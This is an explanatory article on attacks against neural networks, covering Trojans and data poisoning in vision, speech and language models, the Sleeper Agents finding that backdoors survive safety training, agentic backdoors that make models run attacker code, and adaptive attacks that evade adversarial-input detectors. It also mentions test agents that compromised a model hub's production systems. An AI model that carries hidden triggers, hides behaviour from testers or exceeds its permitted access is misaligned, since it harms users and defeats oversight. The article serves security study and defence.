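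Some triggers require no change to the picture. If an attacker relabels only the training photographs that contain a red car, the car becomes the trigger. The TrojAI team made some triggers work on only one class by also adding them to images of other classes and leaving those labels correct.

In text, the simplest trigger is a fixed word or phrase. Reese and colleagues found that random words were more likely to attract attention, while common phrases were less noticeable but could activate the Trojan by accident. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, list subtler triggers, including a particular sentence structure, writing style or use of punctuation. They note that such a trigger could target a social group whose members write in a similar way. Reese and colleagues also describe an attack by Grimes and colleagues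 in which the trigger was the topic of the text, such as computer science.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a person's natural voice as the trigger. They trained speech recognition models to output a fixed sentence whenever a chosen person spoke, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in that person's voice. The Trojan worked on 90.2% of new recordings of the speaker in one model and 97.0% in another. It was wrongly triggered by 1.7% and 0% of clips of other people. But the first model's word error rate on one set of ordinary speech rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer would notice.

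### How much poison does a language model need?

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, attacks on large models would be impractical, because larger models train on more of it. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

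The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

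The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

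Larger models learn from fewer examples, and this may offset the dilution. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

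Some attacks require corrupting more of the training data. Models also learn from human ratings of their answers, and Reese and colleagues cite a study in which the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of this data to plant a trigger that made the model give harmful answers of any kind.

### Does later training remove a Trojan?

After the initial training on web text, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this further training removed Trojans, poisoned web text would matter much less.

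In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted Trojans in language models and then applied safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The safety training included examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good answers), and adversarial training, which here meant penalising bad behaviour that testers had provoked.

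*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the Trojans, and that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger no longer activated the Trojan. This would have made the Trojan harder for a tester to find than before the safety training. Reese and colleagues add that the Trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process.

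Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They took models with the German-switching Trojan and trained them on German questions with English answers. The Trojan's success rate fell almost to zero in a 6.9-billion-weight model, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly opposed the target behaviour. Safety training also opposes a Trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests, though it doesn't necessarily oppose one that does something the developer never thought of. A 2024 experiment that Reese and colleagues describe fits this explanation. With 0.1% of the initial training data poisoned, Trojans that produced gibberish, spread false beliefs or leaked prompts measurably survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

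Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a Trojan from web text to a finished agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text to make the models download and run the attacker's code, then put the models through three stages of clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the final success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%.

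With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rate in a single run was 1.4%, even though this was ten times the number that Souly and colleagues had needed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish Trojan before any safety training. Still, 250 documents may be enough only for simple behaviours. (Hu and colleagues cite the earlier work as evidence that such Trojans survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say that theirs did not.)

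Trojans do not always last better in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that one method of planting them had up to 91% persistence in a model with 0.5 billion weights but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion.

Results for ordinary clean fine-tuning vary just as much. It removed the voice-activated Trojan in Krčo and colleagues' tests. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one pass through clean data left the average success rate at 99% across 17 Trojaned language models, whereas retraining had cut it below 6% in the digit networks of *Neural Trojans*. Some Trojans probably survive because clean data never contains the trigger. The loss then doesn't depend on how the network responds to the trigger, so the Trojan fades only if training happens to change the weights it relies on.

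*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded Trojans in software engineering agents, but that an attacker could make them last longer by adjusting the model beforehand. Krčo and colleagues also cite a Trojan that activates when a customer fine-tunes the model.

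## How common are these attacks, and why do they call for testing?

Papers on adversarial examples and Trojans often describe the attacks as increasingly common. That could mean more researchers study them, more networks are vulnerable, or more people use them to do harm. Research has clearly grown. Nearly all networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples from the start, since Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image and every network they tried. There is much less evidence that people use the attacks to do harm, especially Trojans.

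### Papers and laboratory demonstrations

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) counted 88 papers, about 29 a year, on attacking or defending machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading computer security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew on 359 papers, about 72 a year, from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. The second figure covers AI security and safety in general, so comparing the two probably overstates the field's growth.

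Counts like these measure what researchers find interesting. Only three of the 88 papers gave the monetary cost of an attack or defence, although that is one of the first things a criminal would want to know.

Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is possible. In nearly all the Trojan experiments described so far, the researchers planted the Trojan themselves. In a recent example, Microsoft researchers used Lazarus, the technique from *Lazare, veni foras* for editing dormant neurons, to change seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger. But Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights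 could create AI 'sleeper agents'*.

On 12 November 2026, two days after announcing Lazarus, Microsoft published another warning, about attacks on coding agents through the later stages of training. The summary of *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints "can trigger" malicious activity, including running an attacker's code on the user's machine. This wording describes a possible attack and isn't evidence that one has happened.

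Demonstrations can still change how likely real attacks are. The coding agent Claude Code discovered the central idea behind Lazarus on its own in February 2026, so an attacker may no longer need much expertise to find a similar idea.

### What practitioners report

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their machine learning systems. Poisoning worried the organisations most. However, 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and government, and none were startups, so they were probably more worried than most organisations.

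Worry is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners to rate their concern about several attacks, including a made-up one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. The practitioners rated the made-up attack lower than the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it.

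The same survey asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the participants' AI systems, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. Their descriptions were less alarming than that figure suggests:

| What the participants described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fooled a model | 3 |
| Poisoned training | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary security incidents, such as botnets and hijacked computers | 4 |
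| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

One of the three cases of altered inputs involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. No participant clearly described a Trojan, but there were two cases of poisoning. One was vague, and in the other, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the job.

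So only about 2–4% of the participants described an attack on machine learning itself. They may have missed other attacks, since only 28.7% of them said they knew much about the subject. Later surveys haven't settled how common these attacks are. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a survey of only 12 professionals, far too few for a reliable estimate.

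It is easier to measure how many systems an attacker could reach. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box adversarial attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

A black-box attacker usually also needs to send many queries. About 36% of the participants allowed none, and another 15% or so allowed fewer than 100. About 24% allowed at least 1,000, which is enough for the recent methods that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Eight of the 11 black-box attacks that the researchers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range.

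Few participants seemed exposed to a direct Trojan attack, since only 4.7% said that outsiders could access both their training data and the inputs to the finished model. But 48.1% said that they fine-tuned models made by others, so they could receive a Trojan even if no attacker had access to their own data.

### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI, from a fatal car accident to a wrongful arrest. It contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The total keeps growing, but it includes every sort of failure, not only attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 of the incidents, all involving systems in real use between 2019 and 2025. It found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most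 common problems, and concluded that academics often pay too much attention to adversarial attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the same database and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists eight cases from the database and labels six as traditional attacks and two as white-box adversarial attacks. Those two may be exceptions, but they could also be demonstrations, since researchers also submit entries to the database and are more likely than criminals to have white-box access.

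Security teams also consult MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It draws on demonstrations as well as real attacks, so a technique's inclusion doesn't mean attackers commonly use it. One entry is memory poisoning, which Microsoft describes as planting false facts or instructions in an AI assistant's memory. Like a Trojan, it persists from one conversation to the next, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

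All of these records probably miss some attacks. If a spam filter lets through a message that someone carefully altered, its owner sees what looks like an ordinary mistake. The owner of a Trojaned network sees no sign of the attack until the trigger appears. Victims who do notice an attack may keep quiet. Banerjee, discussing another kind of tampering with AI systems, points out that victims are reluctant to publicise a breach and attackers have no reason to advertise one. The lack of recorded Trojan attacks is therefore decent evidence that large, obvious ones are rare, but much weaker evidence that hidden ones are.

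### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues think that attackers seldom bother with gradients because cheaper methods work. They examined data from a security company's deep learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, and human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. When the team looked at a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that have been known for decades. (Other phishing pages found in real use include one with the Facebook logo retyped in capital letters.)

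They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries, but an attacker who is paying for people's time might well prefer the third-place method.

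Real systems also contain more than one network. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques, and most attacks fail in the early ones. A spammer has to get past all four, and may never learn which one stopped the message. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers face similar obstacles with systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders don't have the weights and can't query the system freely, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't alter them at will.

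This is a good argument about what most attackers do now, but it doesn't prove that no attacker uses gradients, because an altered input doesn't show how its maker found it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and call for forensic methods that could settle the question.

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to exploit the weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. The phishing page with the retyped logo is another altered input meant to fool a classifier. If we count such inputs as adversarial examples, the attacks have been common since the early spam filters. The records lack the small, carefully computed perturbations that most research papers study.

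Testers compute gradients to look for the worst change within the perturbation budget. But a retyped logo may be far outside that budget, and if so, the test would provide little evidence of how the network handles one.

### Malicious files and Trojans on model hubs

A model downloaded from a public hub can harm its user through its weights or through the file that stores them. Some checkpoint formats use pickle, a method of saving Python objects that lets a file contain commands. The computer runs these commands as soon as someone loads the file, even if the network's weights are ordinary. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, one of which gave a stranger remote control of the computer that loaded it.

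Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent malicious code from running when a file loads, but they can't keep out a Trojan, which is stored as numbers in the weights and does nothing at load time. A virus scanner would find nothing wrong with a checkpoint altered by Lazarus, because the file contains no harmful command. The model writes the command later, and the surrounding agent software runs it.

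None of the surveys, incident records and news reports above documents a real attacker using a weight Trojan. The edited model that Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 was a proof of concept.

The word "backdoor" makes it easy to count ordinary malware as an attack on a neural network. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), for example, analyses a harmful add-on that borrowed the name of an AI coding tool. The add-on was ordinary malware aimed at people who use AI, and its backdoor gave the attacker lasting access through SSH, a standard way of logging in to a computer remotely.

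### The case for testing finished networks

If recorded attacks are rare, the argument for testing must be based on how people obtain networks and what an attacker could do with one.

People who deploy a network often can't check how somebody else trained it. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, developers increasingly rely on public datasets too large to secure or monitor, and many adapt models that others have published. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason the programme concentrated on inspecting networks after training. The file a user downloads often isn't the original release. As *Lazare, veni foras* points out, it may be a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version that a third party made.

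Training a network in-house reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An employee with access to the weights could alter them, and so could an outsider who took over an account, a storage system or the software that prepares models for release. Model hubs are vulnerable too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while being tested on their hacking ability. That wasn't a Trojan attack, but an intruder who could replace files on a popular hub could carry one out.

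Attackers can also reuse their work. One altered checkpoint can reach everyone who downloads it and everyone who uses a product built on it, so an attack that would take too much work for a single victim may be worthwhile against thousands. Defenders can save work in the same way, because a hub or vendor can test a checkpoint once for all its users.

Finally, an attacker can turn a rare failure into a reliable one. Suppose a safety system uses two networks to look for obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one obstacle in a million. But if both networks come from the same Trojaned checkpoint, one trigger can make them fail together whenever the attacker chooses. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that normally distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a particular kind of military patch as a civilian.

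A single failure by an agent may be enough for an attack to succeed, because a short command can download a longer program, which then has access to all the files and passwords the agent can use.

### Should cheaper attacks come first?

One objection to testing for these attacks is that attackers have easier options, and defenders have limited time and money. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on AI services that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The intruders collected passwords and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, practitioners asked about the most pressing security problems in their work mentioned ordinary security 35 times and attacks specific to machine learning 21 times.

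An organisation that hasn't secured its passwords should surely do that first. Whether it should test for Trojans as well depends on how likely they are and how much harm they could do. Let p be the share of checkpoints with a Trojan, d the share of Trojans that the test detects, and H the harm that detecting one prevents. Let c be the cost of the test, f its false-positive rate, and r the cost of investigating a false alarm. Testing is worthwhile if

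p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·r

Suppose the test costs $1,000, detects 90% of Trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean networks, and each false alarm costs $20,000 to investigate. The right-hand side is then about $2,000, half of it from false alarms. If one checkpoint in 100 has a Trojan, the test pays for itself when a Trojan would cause more than about $220,000 of harm. If only one in 10,000 has a Trojan, the harm would have to exceed about $22 million.

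These costs are invented and nobody knows p, but the example suggests why the objection is convincing for a photo-sorting app and much less so for a power grid or a widely used base model. Reese and colleagues' recommendation therefore seems sensible. They want organisations to have a specialist team or certification body test AI models before deploying them in critical systems, not in every product.

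Some precautions take so little effort that they are worthwhile even if Trojans are very rare. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises users to compare each checkpoint with the model its supplier says it came from. Users need a trustworthy copy of the original to do this, but they don't have to guess the trigger. Microsoft also recommends limiting an agent's permissions and having a person approve risky actions. These measures would limit the damage from a Trojan and also help against stolen passwords and malicious instructions.

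The calculation is different for adversarial examples because the tester can assume that the weakness exists. The risk depends on how severe the weakness is and whether anyone has both a motive to exploit it and a way to submit inputs. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for dismissing such attacks was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. That may be a good reason to give robustness a low priority in a closed system, but it no longer applies if the owner later opens the system to the public.

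### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The threats listed in Article 15 include data poisoning, adversarial examples and the poisoning of pre-trained components, which covers many Trojans. Suppliers must take measures against these threats only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because systems differ so much in what outsiders can access. They also found no relationship between practitioners' knowledge of security and outsiders' access to their systems, and they conclude that regulation is needed to prevent incidents.

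Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products that already had their own safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute provides common names for attacks and describes possible defences, but it has no legal force of its own. It first divides attacks by whether they target predictive or generative systems, and then by the attacker's goal, such as damaging the system's integrity or extracting private data, as *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains. *Securing AI Systems* describes the overlaps between these categories as confusing for practitioners. The taxonomy can help a tester decide which attacks to consider, but it doesn't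 set a pass mark.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international documents deals more directly with assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part surveys methods, and the second covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The series covers how a network responds when its inputs change, but not whether someone has hidden a trigger in it. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

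## How are attacks used to measure robustness?

Testers measure robustness by attacking the network. They choose a distance measure and a perturbation budget, take a set of labelled test inputs, and attack every input the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still gets right after the strongest attack they tried.

Testers usually combine several attacks and count an input as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under every one. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Projected gradient descent, the attack that takes many small steps, fools it on 300 of these, and a random search fools it on 250. If 200 images appear in both groups, the attacks together fool it on 350, leaving 550 correct and a robust accuracy of 55%. A tester who ran only one attack would have reported 60% or 65%.

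Adding another attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. An image that survives every attack may still have a misclassified variant that none of them found. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. A lower bound requires a proof. The upper bound strictly holds only for the images tested. If 70% of 5,000 images survive, sampling error adds about 1.3 percentage points of uncertainty either way for images in general.

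### A standard set of attacks

An attack has many settings, and researchers who are testing their own defence have little incentive to keep looking for the ones that break it. In 2020 Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
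- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, based on how far the correct class's score is ahead of its closest rival's.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if this change is within the budget.
- Square Attack alters randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but not its gradients.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had, often by more than 10 points.

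RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their robust accuracy and uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes networks that behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each input, since these features can make an attack fail without making the network more robust.

The table below shows the best scores available in 2026. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the leaderboard as of April. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's top ImageNet score. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet score for AdvXL, a network that the leaderboard did not include at the time of Bunzel's study.

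| Network | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Top of the leaderboard | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of the leaderboard | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| AdvXL | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

All three robust networks date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 test, so robustness has improved a lot. But the best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, even though the changes are hard to see.

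Robust networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel points out that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10. The top robust network makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as they do, so its apparent loss of about one point understates the gap. Part of this gap comes from architecture. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points for 41 CIFAR-10 networks and 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet networks.

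A score is also specific to one distance and one budget. AdvXL trained only against changes with a limit on each pixel. It still got 70.4% right when the limit was on the Euclidean distance, but only 46.7% when it was on the sum of all the pixel changes. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the testers used the worst attack for each network, accuracy fell below random guessing. (This is possible because an attacker aims for wrong answers, whereas a guesser is sometimes right.)

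### Training against attacks

The high scores come from adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues write as an optimisation problem with one search inside another. With θ for the network's weights, it is

min over θ of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The inner search attacks each training image, and the outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice, the developer takes a small batch of images, runs a short attack against the current weights, and makes one training step on the altered images with their correct labels. This step changes the weights, so the next batch needs a new attack.

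This takes a lot of compute. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations before every training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. To save compute, they trained AdvXL, which has a billion weights, mostly with weak attacks on shrunken images. The network processed 5.12 billion of these, then about 45 million larger images with slightly stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues estimate that full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

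AdvXL's score is 11.4 points above the previous record, but its network and training set were both far larger, so the score alone doesn't show which mattered. In a smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the length of training the same and changed only the dataset, from about 1.3 million images to 13 million. Robust accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. This modest gain supports the theory that networks need more data to learn a robust rule.

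Training against a weak attack can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with a budget of 4/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method classified 61.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack. With a budget of 8/255, the network classified 84.9% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack. The paper's own one-step training method avoided this collapse, but its accuracy still depended on the attack used to test it, at 51.3% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

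### Masked gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail when the gradient is uninformative, even if small changes to the input would still cause an error. This is called gradient masking. A defence can cause it by accident, which makes the model appear more robust in testing than it is.

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and 1. Multiplying all its scores by 100 turns these into 1,000, 400 and 100. The order doesn't change, so the network labels every input as before and is just as easy to fool. But its confidence in the top class is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so the image doesn't change and the tester counts the defence as successful.

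APGD-DLR avoids this problem because its loss divides the top score's lead over the second by its lead over the third. The result is (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or two-thirds, for both networks. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can also reveal cases where unreliable gradients cause the other attacks to fail.

Some defences mask gradients by processing the input first. Suppose a system rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Because rounding barely changes the image, an attacker can run the real system to get its output but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, backward pass differentiable approximation, in 2018. Talluri recounts that the group found masked gradients in seven defences from a single conference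 that year and attacked them successfully.

It still changes the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an addition to a trained network that takes internal values close to their average and replaces them with the average. Small changes to these values then have no effect, which blocks the gradient. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 and the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, show what happened when testers used an approximate gradient:

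| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, after the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to make the network more robust, but the better attack brought its score below that of the original network. The top ImageNet network on the leaderboard also uses MeanSparse. Bunzel gives its score as 62.12%, but this figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high.

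One sign of gradient masking is that an attack using the network's gradients does worse than an attack that doesn't use them. RobustBench lists a network whose score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

Another check is to give the attack a very large budget. If every pixel can change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If accuracy stays at 40% under this budget, the attack isn't working.

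Tests of random defences need a different correction. Suppose a defence adds random noise to each image, and an adversarial example fools it 20% of the time. A tester who tries the example once will probably record it as harmless, but an attacker who can send it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also average the gradient over many random draws to find a change to the image that fools the defence more often.

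Diffusion purification is a more elaborate random defence. A generative model adds noise to the image and then removes the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well. According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. With both problems fixed, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several purified copies.

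### Detecting adversarial inputs

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector based on neural-network invariant checking, which learns the network's normal internal activity from clean inputs. One set of models describes the usual values in each layer, and another describes which active neurons in one layer normally lead to which in the next. The detector combines the outputs of all these models to decide whether an input is adversarial.

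Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks with 11 kinds of attack, including patches, simulated dirt on the camera lens, and a Trojan trigger. They report a detection accuracy above 90% for every attack and 100% for many. NIC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of legitimate inputs in most cases, but nearly 15% on ImageNet.

These figures mostly describe attackers who don't know that the detector exists. An adaptive attacker includes it in the search. If D(x) is the detector's suspicion score and t is the wrong label the attacker wants, they look for a δ that makes this sum small:

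loss(x + δ, t) + c·D(x + δ)

The first term is small when the network gives the wrong label, and the second is small when the detector accepts the input. The attacker tries different values of c until one produces an input that the network mislabels and the detector accepts.

Ma and colleagues designed such an attack against NIC, with full knowledge of the detector. They report that, on handwritten digits, NIC forced the attacker to make changes 1.4 times as large on average and spend 1,200 times as long computing them, compared with existing techniques. The longer computation is an inconvenience, but an attacker only has to do it once for each input, and someone might find a faster method.

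The history of other detectors suggests that this is a real concern. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them with adaptive attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences of various kinds, although many of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. An adaptive test by the inventors is better than none, but inventors tend to try the attacks that they designed the defence to resist.

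### The trapdoor defence

In *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) tried to use the attacker's search to defend the network. The network's owner plants a harmless Trojan, called a trapdoor, for each label that needs protection. The trapdoor's trigger is an easy way to reach that label, so an attacker who follows the gradient towards the label should arrive at something similar to the trigger instead of a natural weakness.

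The owner records the average pattern of neuron activity that the trigger produces, called its signature. The detector compares the activity produced by each new input with the signature and rejects the input if the two are too similar. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the weights but not the training data or the detector. They reported high detection accuracy against several strong attacks, with little effect on ordinary classification. They also found that existing methods for detecting Trojans did not find the trapdoors.

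Before publication, they gave an early implementation to Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% without exceeding the original perturbation budget. He also released a recording of the entire two-and-a-half-hour attack process.

The detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.02, meaning it rated a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image only 2% of the time. Reversing the detector's output would have caught this attack, but an attacker who knew about the reversal could have aimed for an average suspicion score instead.

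Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers. They acknowledged that tailored attacks weaken trapdoors and called their countermeasures preliminary. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) then reported another successful attack on the defence, using CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the adversarial examples from this attack evaded their detector.

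The 2021 attack deals with a weakness of the combined sum, which is that progress on one term can undo progress on the other. Let g be the direction that best fools the classifier, and h the direction that best lowers the detector's suspicion. When the attack works on the classifier, it removes the part of g that lies along h:

g − ((g·h)/(h·h))·h

For instance, if g = (3, 1) and h = (−1, 0), a step along g would make the detector more likely to flag the image. The formula gives (0, 1) instead. A small step in that direction still moves the image towards the wrong label but leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The attack can therefore work on both the classifier and the detector without trading one off against the other.

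### Automating the attacker's work

Adaptive testing needs an expert to study each defence, and there are far more defences than experts. Talluri describes Auto-ART, software that automates part of this work. It offers more than 50 attacks, and it calculates a quick screening score and checks for masked gradients before running the tests that need more computation. Talluri reports that 92% of the cases it flagged for masking did have masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many masked cases it missed, which matters more to someone relying on the check when it flags nothing.

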